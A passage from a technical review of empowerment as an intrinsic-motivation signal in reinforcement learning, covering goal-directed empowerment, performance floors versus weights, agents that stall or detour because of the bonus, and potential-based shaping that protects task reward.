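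The gap $V^*(s) - \mathbb{E}[Q(s,A^n)]$ is the *regret*, so setting a minimum value is the same as setting a maximum regret. Maximizing empowerment within a regret limit is a familiar problem in communication engineering, where each input to a channel has a cost, such as transmission power. Li, Andrei and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Capacity-Cost Functions for Continuous Channels in Wasserstein Space*, define the capacity-cost function as the largest mutual information that a sender can achieve within a limit on average cost. *A Generalized Typicality for Abstract Alphabets* (2014) proves that this function is increasing and concave. At any one state, therefore, the first small amount of regret that a designer allows adds the most empowerment, and further regret adds less and less.

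### The modified Blahut–Arimoto update

To solve the problem, Catenacci Volpi and Polani turn the constraint into a term of the objective, using the Lagrangian

$$\mathcal{L} = I(A^n;S_{t+n}\mid s) + \mu_s\Big(\sum_{a^n}p(a^n)\,Q(s,a^n) - \bar{Q}_s\Big) + \lambda\Big(1-\sum_{a^n}p(a^n)\Big).$$

The multiplier $\mu_s$ weights task value, and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm starts with equal probabilities for all sequences and repeats two steps:

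1. Compute how much information each sequence conveys through its outcome:
$$D_k(a^n) = \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a^n)\log\frac{P(s'\mid s,a^n)}{\sum_{b^n}p_k(b^n)\,P(s'\mid s,b^n)}$$

2. Shift probability towards sequences that are informative or good for the task:
$$p_{k+1}(a^n) \propto p_k(a^n)\exp\big(D_k(a^n)+\mu_s Q(s,a^n)\big)$$

When $\mu_s = 0$, this is the plain Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Li and colleagues describe the version for channels with costs, which has the same form but subtracts a weighted cost instead of adding a weighted task value.

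Increasing the multiplier $\mu$ gives the task more weight relative to empowerment, whereas increasing the bonus weight $\beta$ gives it less. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ has the same role as $\mu$ in the joint objective of Leibfried and colleagues.

To find the multiplier for a given floor, the designer first tries $\mu_s=0$. If the distribution that maximizes ordinary empowerment already meets the floor, the constraint does not reduce empowerment. Otherwise, $\mu_s$ must be positive and the solution meets the floor exactly. Li and colleagues mention searching for such a multiplier by bisection, which reruns the whole algorithm for each trial value, or by dual ascent, which adjusts the multiplier while the algorithm runs.

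A small example shows the effect of $\mu$. Suppose the robot stands on a large open floor where its moves never fail, each step has a reward of $-1$, and the horizon is one step. Standing still wastes one step. If the dock lies diagonally from the robot, two of the four moves are on a shortest route, and the other two waste two steps each. If the dock lies due north, only one move is on a shortest route, and the other three waste two steps each. All five actions have different results, so the best probabilities are proportional to $e^{\mu Q}$. The table gives $\mu$ per nat.

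| $\mu$ | Dock on a diagonal: empowerment | Regret | Dock straight ahead: empowerment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.32 bits | 1.00 | 2.32 bits | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1.90 bits | 0.34 | 1.79 bits | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.16 bits | 0.03 | 0.34 bits | 0.06 |
| Very large | 1 bit | 0 | 0 bits | 0 |

When the dock is on a diagonal, the robot can keep one bit of empowerment without taking extra steps, because it can choose between two equally short routes. Raising $\mu$ from 0 to 1 loses 0.43 bits and saves two thirds of a step, while raising it from 1 to 3 loses another 0.73 bits and saves only another third of a step.

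In their experiments, Catenacci Volpi and Polani used one $\mu$ for the whole grid instead of choosing a floor for each state. They had considered allowing the same loss of value everywhere, but thought the resulting adjustments would be hard to compare between states. As the table shows, the same $\mu$ permits twice as much regret in one position as in another. A shared multiplier maximizes the average empowerment over all states under a single limit on average regret. The designer therefore doesn't set a floor for any individual state, and in practice is again tuning a weight.

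The published values of $\mu$ may not produce the same behavior in a program that uses natural logarithms throughout, because one step of the derivation puts base-2 logarithms inside a natural exponential.

### From good options to a policy

Moving to the neighboring state with the most goal-directed empowerment does not take the agent to its goal, because the measure counts the options that are good enough from a state and ignores the value of the state itself. At $\mu=3$, the robot has 1.16 bits of goal-directed empowerment when the dock is on a diagonal and 0.34 bits when it is straight ahead. A robot that moved to increase this measure would avoid lining up with the dock, even though it has to line up before it can enter.

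Catenacci Volpi and Polani therefore add a second calculation, which scores each single action by

$$\bar{Q}(s,a) = \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s') + \mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',A^n)\big] + \bar{E}_n(s')\Big].$$

The expectation inside the brackets uses the action distribution that the modified algorithm found for $s'$. The agent takes the action with the highest score. The multiplier applies to future task value but not to the immediate reward, which makes little difference in grids where nearly every step gives the same reward.

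The program computes these scores in one pass, from optimal task values that it calculates beforehand. Catenacci Volpi and Polani first tried a self-consistent version, which calculated the task values of the new policy, used them to recompute goal-directed empowerment, derived another policy from the result, and repeated the process. They dropped this version because it oscillated instead of settling on one policy. They do not explain the oscillation. Leibfried and colleagues did prove convergence for the joint objective of the previous section in small, known environments.

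Under the one-pass rule, the agent may put off the task indefinitely. $Q(s',A^n)$ assumes that the agent will act optimally after the next $n$ actions, but the agent makes a new decision after every step and can rely on the same assumption each time. In one experiment, when $\mu$ was small, the agent stopped at the entrance to a narrow tunnel on the way to its goal.

### The trade-off in a 9 × 9 grid

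The main experiment used a 9 × 9 grid with some walls and a goal. The agent received a reward of −1 per step until it reached the goal, which ended the attempt. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and to each side 10% of the time. The horizon was two steps.

| $\mu$ | Expected task value, averaged over states | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.40 | Climbs to high ordinary empowerment |
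| 0.25 | −8.08 | Always reaches the goal, through highly empowered states where possible |
| 128 | −6.63 | Same as the optimal policy |

With $\mu=0$, the agent's empowerment averaged 1.93 bits and its regret averaged 1.78. Both fell toward zero as $\mu$ grew. At $\mu=128$, goal-directed empowerment was zero in most states and about 0.4 bits in four of them. The one bit available without regret in the diagonal example mostly disappeared because unreliable moves and walls make exact ties between routes rare. At this $\mu$, a sequence that is only a tenth of a step worse has its weight divided by about 360,000 in each update.

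The curve between these extremes shows a designer how many options a given loss of task value would preserve. Catenacci Volpi and Polani interpret the drop from 1.93 bits as the empowerment that the agent invests in its task. If the curve is still high when regret is close to zero, the task has many routes of nearly equal length, and the agent can keep its options open with little loss of task value. If the curve is low there, the task requires precision. In this grid, the agent kept some empowerment at moderate regret because many states offered two perpendicular moves of similar value.

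The regret on the curve, however, measures the reward lost by choosing two actions to keep options open and then acting optimally, not the reward lost by following the policy throughout. An agent that stops at a highly empowered cell loses 1 at every step, so its total loss grows without limit, yet the curve gives the $\mu=0$ agent a regret of only 1.78. Conversely, the regret at $\mu=0.25$ was still about 1.45, although that policy reached the goal from everywhere. Finding out whether an agent reaches the goal therefore also requires running the policy.

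In a larger maze of 23 × 23 cells, with $\mu=1$, two-step goal-directed empowerment was lower along the straight paths to the goal than on either side of them, and it fell further as the paths approached the goal. The task left the agent a choice of several routes far from the goal, but only a few precise moves close to it. Cells beside a wall on the side away from the goal also had low empowerment, because the wall blocked some moves and the task discouraged others.

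### Varied shots in robot table tennis

An earlier method applied a similar trade-off to learned robot movements. Gabriel, Akrour and colleagues, in *Empowered Skills* (2017), wanted a robot to learn many good ways of doing a task, since an opponent at table tennis can easily predict a robot that always plays the same shot. Their policy $\pi$ is a probability distribution over the parameters of a whole movement, and it maximizes

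$$J(\pi) + \beta H(O),$$

where $J$ is the expected task reward and $H(O)$ is the entropy of an outcome that the designer chooses, such as the place where the ball lands. The method has no performance floor. It does contain a constraint, but this only limits how far the policy can change in one update.

The entropy term also only approximates empowerment. Like the next-state entropy that Baram and colleagues started from, it includes any randomness in the environment, and it measures the variety of what the robot actually does rather than the options available to it.

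In the simulated table tennis task, a robot arm with nine joints earned more reward the closer the returned ball landed to a target near the edge of the table. The arm started from an imitated stroke and trained for 100 rounds of 50 shots. Gabriel and colleagues ran five trials for each weight and five for relative entropy policy search (REPS), the algorithm they built theirs on.

| Method | Average reward | Entropy of landing position (nats) |
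|---|---|---|
| REPS, no diversity term | 18.12 ± 0.02 | −8.12 ± 1.77 |
| $\beta=10$ | 17.69 ± 0.19 | −3.71 ± 0.89 |
| $\beta=100$ | 17.41 ± 0.50 | −2.90 ± 0.62 |
| $\beta=1000$ | 10.54 ± 5.39 | −1.65 ± 0.83 |

The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, so only differences in entropy matter. Each additional nat corresponds to a spread about 2.7 times as large. The smallest weight therefore multiplied the effective landing area by roughly 80 and reduced the reward by 2%. The next weight roughly doubled the area again and brought the total reduction in reward to 4%. The largest weight reduced the reward by 42%, because some shots ended in the net. Even at $\beta=100$, two of 50 sampled shots missed the table. As $\beta$ grew, the center of the shots moved from the target towards the middle of the opponent's half, which kept many of the more varied shots on the table.

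When Gabriel and colleagues instead chose the ball's speed at impact as the outcome, the speeds became more varied and the landing places stayed closer together. In a separate reaching task, the outcome was the position of the arm's middle joint. They compared the new method with MORE, an algorithm that keeps the movement parameters random for longer. MORE's parameters ended up far more random than the new method's, but its joint positions were less varied. Varied movements alone are therefore not enough to produce varied outcomes, which matches the difference between action entropy and information in the previous section.

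The experiments included no opponent, so they do not show whether varied shots win more points. Gabriel and colleagues regard their use of a single normal distribution as the policy as the main limitation. This policy varies its shots around one average movement, so it cannot represent two separate techniques.

### Setting a floor or tuning a weight

The table tennis results show why a weight is hard to choose. Increasing $\beta$ from 10 to 100 hardly changed the reward, but increasing it to 1000 ruined the reward, and a designer could not have predicted this from the value of $\beta$ alone. A floor states the acceptable loss directly, in units of task performance. With a floor, it also doesn't matter whether empowerment is measured in bits or nats. If the estimate of empowerment doubles everywhere, the multiplier that meets the floor doubles too, and the best policy stays the same.

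At a single state, setting a floor on task performance and putting a weight on task reward can reach the same solutions, because the trade-off curve is concave and each point on it corresponds to some multiplier. Over many steps and with learned policies, the two methods can differ. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) compared them directly. DOMiNO trains a set of policies to behave as differently as possible, while each must earn at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best task value. During training, the weight on the task reward rises when a policy falls below this floor and drops when the policy meets it. DOMiNO maximizes diversity rather than empowerment, and measures it by the distance between the policies' average joint positions and speeds.

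In a test with ten policies for making a simulated walker stand, changing a fixed weight shifted the results abruptly from diverse but poor policies to good but similar ones, while changing $\alpha$ traded diversity against task reward smoothly. A weighted sum can jump like this when the trade-off curve is not concave, and Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that their diversity problem lacks the mathematical form that would prevent it. The comparison still supports using floors for learned behavior, though it covers only one fairly easy task.

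*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces SMERL, an algorithm that is closer to empowerment. SMERL maximizes the mutual information between a skill and the states it visits, while keeping each skill's return within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. The designer first trains an ordinary soft actor-critic agent and uses its highest return as the optimum. SMERL then adds a diversity reward only in attempts whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of that value.

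Kumar and colleagues trained five skills on each of three simulated robots, then introduced obstacles, pushes or failing motors. The robot tried each skill once and kept the best. SMERL was at least as robust as soft actor-critic in every kind of test. Simply adding the diversity reward to the task reward gave results worse than or similar to SMERL's, except for the walking robot with failing motors and, to some degree, with an obstacle. Each result averages three training runs. SMERL still uses a fixed weight on its diversity reward, and Zahavy and colleagues found that SMERL needed careful tuning to match DOMiNO.

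A minimum performance requirement is less useful before the agent knows how well it could do. SMERL gives no diversity reward until an attempt is nearly optimal, so its diversity term cannot help an agent find its first reward. DOMiNO sets its requirement as a fraction of the best value, which it estimates from a policy trained on the task reward alone. Until that policy receives some reward, the required value is zero and the requirement excludes no behavior. A bonus with a small weight can guide the agent from the first step, but it does not guarantee any level of final performance.

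Goal-directed empowerment has so far worked only in small grids, with horizons of up to four steps. Like the plain Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, it needs exact outcome probabilities for every action sequence, and it assumes the agent observes the full state. Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest extending it to continuous states by using existing approximations of empowerment. Li and colleagues have since computed the capacity-cost function for continuous inputs by gradually moving a set of sample inputs towards better ones. But they tested this on models of communication channels with known output probabilities.

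Even if the agent learned the model, the method would still need the optimal task values, because the performance floor depends on them. Catenacci Volpi and Polani get these values by solving the task with value iteration before they compute any goal-directed empowerment, so their method cannot reduce the experience an agent needs to learn that task.

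## When keeping options open stops the agent from finishing the task

As shown earlier, a weighted bonus can add up to more than the reward for docking, so the robot earns more by standing in the hall forever. A short calculation gives the weight at which this happens.

### The largest weight at which the robot still docks

Suppose that the dock opens directly off the hall, so the robot has the same empowerment $E$ in every cell on its way. Each step earns a bonus of $\beta E$. Docking earns a task reward of $R$, and after that the robot earns nothing more. A robot that starts $d$ moves from the dock and goes straight there has a return of

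$$\beta E\,\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^{d-1}R,$$

while one that never docks has a return of $\beta E/(1-\gamma)$. Docking gives the higher return if

$$\beta < \frac{R(1-\gamma)}{\gamma E}.$$

Postponing docking by one step adds one bonus and multiplies the task reward by $\gamma$. The distance $d$ cancels out because a greater distance discounts the gain and the loss equally. If postponing once increases the return, postponing again does too, so the robot either docks by a shortest route or never docks.

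With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and 2.32 bits of empowerment on open floor, the limit on the empowerment weight is 0.0044. A more far-sighted agent stalls at smaller weights. The limit is 0.048 at $\gamma = 0.9$ but only 0.00043 at $\gamma = 0.999$. A longer empowerment horizon also lowers the limit. In five steps the robot can reach 61 cells of a large open floor, which gives 5.93 bits and a limit of 0.0017.

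The limit also depends on what happens at the dock and on how the task pays:

| Task | The robot docks if | Limit on $\beta$ at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Docking pays 1 and ends the attempt | $\beta < R(1-\gamma)/(\gamma E)$ | 0.0044 |
| Docking pays 1; the robot then stays in the dock, which counts as a dead end worth 1 bit | $\beta < R(1-\gamma)/(\gamma(E-1))$ | 0.0076 |
| Docking pays 1 the first time; the robot can then return to the hall | $\beta < R/(\gamma(E-1))$ | 0.76 |
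| Every step costs 1; docking ends the attempt | $\beta < 1/E$ | 0.43 |

In the second task, docking reduces the robot's empowerment by 1.32 bits per step instead of 2.32. In the third, it loses those 1.32 bits for only one step, so the limit is a hundred times as high. In the last task, the robot receives a penalty of 1 per step, which totals 100 if it waits forever, and it stalls only if the bonus for a step exceeds that step's penalty. Rasheed and colleagues' tool-using robot also received a penalty of 1 per step. At their weight of 0.07, it would have needed more than 14 bits of object empowerment to stall, but it had 4.3 bits beside the picker.

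With a time limit, a robot whose empowerment weight is high enough to make it stall will still dock if it can observe the time remaining. It collects bonuses until the last moment and then docks, because it has no further bonuses to lose.

If the dock is back at the end of a corridor, whether the robot docks can depend on where it starts. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a corridor of 20 cells with 1.58 bits of empowerment each, a robot at the hall end docks only if $\beta$ is below 0.0041. A robot in the cell next to the dock still docks for $\beta$ up to 0.0046, since retreating to the hall would take 20 steps. If $\beta$ is between these two values, a designer who tests the robot only from cells near the dock would not see that it fails to dock from the hall end.

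More training does not remove the incentive to stall. A curiosity bonus usually fades as the agent learns its surroundings, but the empowerment of the hall stays the same. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a persistent bonus changes the decision problem and may bias the trained policy away from the optimum.

### Constants matter when an attempt can end

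As mentioned earlier, adding a constant to the bonus changes the agent's incentives only if attempts can end. If the designer adds $c$ to the empowerment estimate and an attempt ends after $T$ steps, the return rises by

$$\beta c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma},$$

which is larger for longer attempts. In the stalling condition, $E + c$ then replaces $E$. With $c = -2.32$, standing on open floor earns nothing, and the robot docks at any weight. But every corridor cell now has a negative bonus. If the robot could also end the attempt by falling down a staircase, a large weight might make the nearest staircase more attractive than a distant dock.

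An estimator can contain such a constant without the designer noticing it. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained agents to perform skills that a network can tell apart. The agent's bonus in state $s$ while performing skill $z$ is

$$\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct skill and $p$ is the probability of choosing that skill. With $N$ equally likely skills, the second term adds a constant $\log N$. Without this constant the bonus is never positive, so the best policy ends the attempt as soon as possible. With it, the bonus is never negative as long as the network does no worse than chance, so the agent has a reason to stay alive. Eysenbach and colleagues keep the constant but suggest removing it for tasks such as mountain car, where a car should reach the top of a hill quickly.

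The same bias appears in imitation learning, where a network rewards an agent for behaving like an expert. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal, but an agent can also go back and repeat the first move before finishing. At $\gamma = 0.99$, finishing directly is better only if the first move earns less than 2% of the final move's reward. With a common learned reward that is always positive, the first move earns 63% of the final move's reward, so the agent does better by looping. This is the stalling condition for a loop of two steps, only one of which earns a reward.

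In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents that received only positive rewards failed in every environment, and their attempts always ran to the time limit. Always-negative rewards worked better in two grid games that end only when the agent completes the task. In environments that could also end in other ways, negative rewards led to short attempts and low success rates.

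A constant reward per step can also be useful. In the 2020 paper *Learning to Locomote*, a simulated two-legged walker received a survival bonus of 0, 1 or 5 for every step on which it had not fallen. Walkers trained with a bonus of 1 did best when tested without it. With no bonus, the walker had trouble discovering even a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5 it neglected the rest of its reward. However, this bonus rewarded staying upright, which is part of walking, unlike a reward that the agent collects by waiting in the hall instead of docking.

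*DERAIL* (2020) provides two small tasks that test whether an algorithm is biased toward long or short attempts. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the attempt. Each step earns $+1$ in one task and $-1$ in the other. A bias toward long attempts therefore helps on the first task and hurts on the second, and a bias toward short attempts does the opposite.

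### Stops, detours and late decisions in grid worlds

A weight too small to make the robot stall can still lengthen its route. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, without discounting, and the robot can reach the dock in 10 steps through a corridor or in 14 steps across open floor. If empowerment is 1.58 bits at each step in the corridor and 2.32 bits at each step on the open floor, the longer route gives the higher return once $\beta$ exceeds 0.24. The robot stalls only when $\beta$ exceeds 0.43, so between these weights it always docks but takes four extra steps.

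Catenacci Volpi and Polani observed both kinds of behavior with goal-directed empowerment, where a larger multiplier $\mu$ gives the task more weight. In one experiment, the goal was at the edge of a 12 × 12 grid, behind a narrow tunnel, and all other routes to it were much longer. Each step gave a reward of −1, moves went as intended 80% of the time, and the horizon was four steps.

| $\mu$ | Behavior | Expected task value |
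|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Stops at the tunnel entrance | −14.61 |
| 0.04 | Stops one cell inside the tunnel | −14.49 |
| 0.17 | Reaches the goal from every cell | −13.88 |

The task values differ by only 0.73 because, as explained earlier, they leave out the cost of standing still indefinitely.

These agents stop for a different reason than the robot with the weighted bonus does. They look one step ahead and compare neighboring cells by goal-directed empowerment plus $\mu$ times task value. An agent stops where every step forward would lower its empowerment by more than $\mu$ times the gain in task value. A sharp drop in empowerment at one point on the route can therefore stop the agent, even if the rest of the route leaves it many options.

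A second experiment gave the agent a choice between two goals in a 13 × 13 grid. The route to one goal led through a cell where the penalty was 1.5 instead of 1, and the route to the other led through noisy cells, where the agent slipped sideways with a probability of 0.2. Elsewhere, 99% of moves went as intended. At $\mu = 10.2$ the agent took the noisy route, as the optimal policy does. At $\mu = 6.7$ it took the route with the higher penalty to avoid losing control. In the tunnel experiment, $\mu = 0.17$ had been enough for the agent to reach the goal from everywhere. A value of $\mu$ that makes an agent follow the task in one environment may be far too small in another.

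Both agents began by moving up the same central column, where many good action sequences still led to either goal, and turned off only where they had to choose. Catenacci Volpi and Polani call this delayed commitment. It adds no steps if the shared stretch lies on a shortest route to both goals. The agent at $\mu = 10.2$ behaved like the optimal policy and still decided late. Delay lengthens the path only when the agent leaves its shortest route to keep the second goal within reach.

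### When progress lowers empowerment

The tunnel's walls limit the agent's options, but in other tasks the work itself limits them. The robot arm of Garg and colleagues, described earlier, loses empowerment while it carries a cube. Its empowerment rises again as it lowers and releases the cube, because it can then either back away or pick the cube up again.

A weighted bonus discourages the carry less when the loss of empowerment is temporary. Suppose carrying the cube lowers empowerment by one bit for 20 steps, the task reward of 1 arrives at the end, and empowerment then returns to its earlier level as the attempt continues. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the carry is worthwhile for any weight below 0.045, about ten times the limit for the robot on open floor. If putting the cube in place ends the attempt, the arm also loses all later bonuses, and the much lower limit applies.

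The same estimator shows a similar pattern for a four-legged robot that pushes a ball. Empowerment rises as the robot approaches the ball, drops sharply when the robot kicks it away, and stays low while the ball rolls out of reach. Empowerment peaks just before the second kick, when the ball is at the robot's feet. A plain empowerment bonus therefore discourages kicking the ball away, even though scoring may require it, and favors dribbling, which keeps the ball close.

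Progress on a task can also raise empowerment. In a simulated block world with a stream of lava, Salge and colleagues had an agent choose each action to maximize the 15-step empowerment of the next state, with no task reward. The agent picked up a block because holding it gave it more options, then used it to bridge the lava because access to the far side gave it even more. If the task had been to reach the far side, empowerment would have led the agent there.

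The block-world agent also avoided dying, since a dead agent has no influence. The agent also loses its influence when it succeeds and the attempt ends. A bonus based on empowerment alone therefore discourages success and death equally, and only the task reward distinguishes them.

Some necessary steps permanently reduce the agent's options without ending the attempt. In Viteri and colleagues' example, inspecting the machine turns off the display for good, so the agent with the most empowerment never inspects it. A robot that has to glue two parts together or drop a key through a letterbox faces the same difficulty.

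### How the failures appear in training logs

An agent that values open options can fail in four ways, and the success rate alone does not separate them.

| Symptom | Success rate | Length of attempts | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalling | Near zero | Nearly always the time limit | High total bonus; most time spent in a few cells with high empowerment |
| Detours | Normal | Longer than the shortest route | Higher average empowerment than on the shortest route |
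| Late commitment | Normal | Normal or slightly longer | Routes to different goals coincide until shortly before they must separate |
| Avoiding an irreversible but necessary step | Near zero | Nearly always the time limit | The agent completes every earlier stage, then waits or turns back |

An agent that runs to the time limit without task reward may be stalling, or it may not have found the goal yet. A designer can check by starting some attempts one move from the goal. An agent that has not found the goal will sometimes reach it by accident, while a stalling agent will consistently avoid it. Another sign of stalling is a success rate that rises early in training and then falls while the total bonus keeps growing. A stalling agent that can see the clock may instead reach the goal just before the time limit.

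Detours are easy to overlook because the agent succeeds every time. To find them, the designer needs to compare the agent's routes with the length of the shortest route, or with the routes of an agent trained without the bonus. Late commitment to a goal is visible only if the logs include positions as well as totals. The designer can record how early an observer could predict the agent's goal from its route, and compare the result with the same measurement for an agent that follows the task reward alone.

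For irreversible steps, the designer can log each stage of the task separately. A robot gluing two parts together, for instance, might pick up both in 95% of attempts but join them in only 2%. If estimated empowerment drops at the joining step and does not recover later, that suggests the bonus is causing the failure. Otherwise, the step may just be hard to learn.

### Does flexibility pay when goals change?

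Catenacci Volpi and Polani argue that stopping and taking detours are reasonable if the goal may change. When the goal is still unknown, a highly empowered state is a good place to wait, because some of the options there will probably be useful later. In their interpretation, the agent waits at the tunnel entrance because it has not fully committed to either its present goal or a possible new one, and could pursue either from there.

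One test of the argument used an 18 × 18 grid. The optimal agent took a tunnel to the goal, while the agent with goal-directed empowerment took a longer, more open route around it ($\mu = 0.03$, horizon of three steps). After five to eight steps, the goal jumped without warning to a random cell, and each agent switched to the policy that its own method gives for the new goal. Over 10,000 simulations, the empowered agent's average return after the jump was no worse than the optimal agent's, and perhaps slightly better.

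This is weak support for the argument. The goal moved in every simulation, so the comparison leaves out the disadvantage of the longer route when the goal stays where it is. It also covers only one starting cell and a narrow range of times, and a sudden change of goal is particularly inconvenient in a tunnel. Even under these favorable conditions, the benefit was small or absent.

A simple calculation shows how often the goal would have to change. If the open route costs $c$ extra steps when the goal stays put and saves $g$ steps when it moves, the route pays on average only if the probability of a change exceeds

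$$\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

If the detour adds four steps when the goal stays put and saves half a step when it moves, the goal has to move in more than 89% of attempts for the detour to save steps on average. If the detour saves 12 steps when the goal moves, for example because the agent would otherwise have to drive back out of a long tunnel, the threshold falls to 25%. Flexibility is therefore most valuable where wrong commitments take many steps to undo.

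A designer who knows how likely the goal is to move, and where it might go, can build those probabilities into the task. The agent can then work out how much flexibility is worth keeping. Catenacci Volpi and Polani acknowledge that other methods already plan for uncertain rewards, and do not present goal-directed empowerment as an optimal solution to that problem. Goal-directed empowerment is more useful when the designer expects changes but cannot list them, and it also takes noise into account.

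Indefinite stalling is harder to defend. Waiting for one new instruction may save time once it arrives, but an agent that treats every goal as provisional will also stop short of the new goal if reaching it would similarly reduce its options.

### Open options as the objective itself

Some researchers reject the assumption that the task reward should come first. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) reviews theories in which an internal objective, such as empowerment or a variety of future paths, comes first, and goals and needs arise temporarily to serve it. On these theories, an animal drinks so that it can keep moving and exploring, and external reward is only a means to that end. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes one of these theories in similar terms.

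One of their arguments is that task rewards are hard to write. A dishwashing robot's designer must weigh clean dishes against broken ones, energy use and noise, and the choice of weights is arbitrary. If the robot later moves to a student canteen with no delicate glasses, the reward no longer fits. Another argument is that an agent with several rewards needs a rule to decide which one applies at the moment, then another rule above that one, and so on. A single permanent objective removes the need for these rules.

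On this view, a robot that stays in the hall is working correctly. It should dock when docking preserves its options, for example when its battery is running low, and leave again once it has charged. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that behaved similarly. It lived in a grid with four rooms, lost energy at every step and could refill it at a food source in each room. With five-step empowerment as its objective, the agent repeatedly stayed in the middle of a room until its energy ran low, went to the food, and returned.

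This agent completes the tasks that keep it running, but its objective gives it no reason to do a job that benefits only someone else. Putting a can in a bin leaves a robot with no more options than before. The review's theory is about natural behavior, where no outside designer needs a result. Under that theory, a robot would have reason to finish an assigned job only if finishing affected its future options. The designer would have to arrange this, for instance by supplying power in return for completed work, and would therefore be designing a reward again.

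Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prefer the maximum occupancy principle to empowerment. It maximizes the variety of the agent's future actions and states, and an agent with this objective visited all four rooms. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* repeats the comparison in a 5 × 5 grid with food in two opposite corners. The empowerment agent settled near one food source, while the maximum occupancy agent kept traveling between the two. The horizon explains part of this difference, because the empowerment agent looked five steps ahead and the corners are eight moves apart.

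An agent that values varied paths can also get stuck. Moreno-Bote and colleagues imagine a gambler at a roulette table with countless possible bets. The gambler never leaves, because continuing to play produces an endless variety of actions and outcomes.

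## Using empowerment to speed learning while protecting task performance

A designer who needs an agent to complete its task can still use empowerment to speed up learning, as long as empowerment loses its influence before it reduces task reward. The designer can add an empowerment bonus that cancels out over each attempt, lower the weight on empowerment during training, credit each attempt only for the highest empowerment it reaches, or confine empowerment to a separate training stage. Some of these methods provably leave the best policy unchanged, while others only make a loss of task reward less likely.

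### Empowerment as a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of extra reward never changes which policies are best. The designer assigns every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the task reward at each step. This is *potential-based shaping*. With $\Phi(s)=\beta E(s)$, it is the gain bonus described earlier, except that the discount factor $\gamma$ now multiplies the next state's empowerment.

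The potential of each state on the route enters the total twice, with a plus sign when the robot arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Over an attempt of $N$ steps these pairs cancel, and only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\beta\big(\gamma E(s_{t+1})-E(s_t)\big) = \beta\big(\gamma^N E(s_N) - E(s_0)\big)$$

The table follows a robot that starts in an empty dead end, crosses one cell of the hall and docks, with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$.

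| Move | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end to corridor | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Corridor to hall | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Hall to corridor | −0.90 | −0.73 |
| Corridor to dock | −1.58 | −1.16 |

Apart from rounding, the last column adds up to −1, the negative of the starting cell's empowerment. Any other route to the dock would give the same total. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) explain in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* why this protects the task. The value of every action in a state shifts by the same amount, $-\Phi(s)$, so the best action does not change.

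The incentive to stall disappears for the same reason. A robot on open floor now loses $(1-\gamma)\beta E$ for every step it stands still, which adds up to $-\beta E$ if it never leaves. A robot that docks receives the same $-\beta E$ in shaping rewards plus the task reward, so docking is better at any weight. Going in circles doesn't help either, because a loop of $k$ steps that returns to state $s$ earns $(\gamma^k-1)\beta E(s)$, which is never positive. Forbes and colleagues recall a simulated bicycle from 1998 that received rewards for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles without ever reaching it.

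The cancellation leaves one term that the robot can influence, the potential of the state where the attempt ends. Grzes showed in 2017 that this term can change the best policy and that setting the final potential to zero prevents this. The dock already has zero empowerment, but a time limit can end an attempt in a state that doesn't. Suppose attempts end after 100 steps and the program doesn't set the hall's potential to zero. At $\gamma=0.99$, a robot that waits in the hall keeps $0.99^{100}\times 2.32\,\beta = 0.85\,\beta$, while one that docks on its tenth move earns 0.91, so waiting would be better for any $\beta$ above 1.08.

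A learned estimate of empowerment changes during training, so the potential changes too. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes over time, as long as the program subtracts, when the robot leaves a state, the same value it added when the robot arrived. If the estimate for a hall cell is 2.0 bits when the robot arrives and 2.5 bits when it leaves, subtracting the new estimate leaves half a bit uncancelled. Saving the old estimate or freezing the estimator avoids this.

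### What shaping does for learning speed

The guarantee covers which policy is best but not how long it takes to find. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that this form of shaping is equivalent to changing the initial values. A robot with empowerment as its potential learns as if its value estimates had started at $\beta E(s)$ instead of zero. Experience gradually corrects initial values, so this suits a signal that should help mainly at the start.

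How much shaping helps depends on how closely empowerment resembles the true task values. Ng and colleagues suggested the optimal value function $V^*$ as a potential. With this potential, the best move in each state earns a combined reward of zero on average and every other move earns less, so the robot could choose correctly by looking one step ahead. Empowerment helps in the empty dead ends, where it rewards leaving. But at $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=1$, it subtracts 0.90 from the reward for every move from the hall into a corridor, including the move that leads to the dock. Shaping can therefore make the robot search the corridors less until it has found the dock.

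### Paying a bonus and taking it back

Forbes and colleagues also convert existing bonuses into a form that preserves the best policy. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation, pays the bonus $F_t$ as usual until the last step of the attempt and then subtracts everything it has paid:

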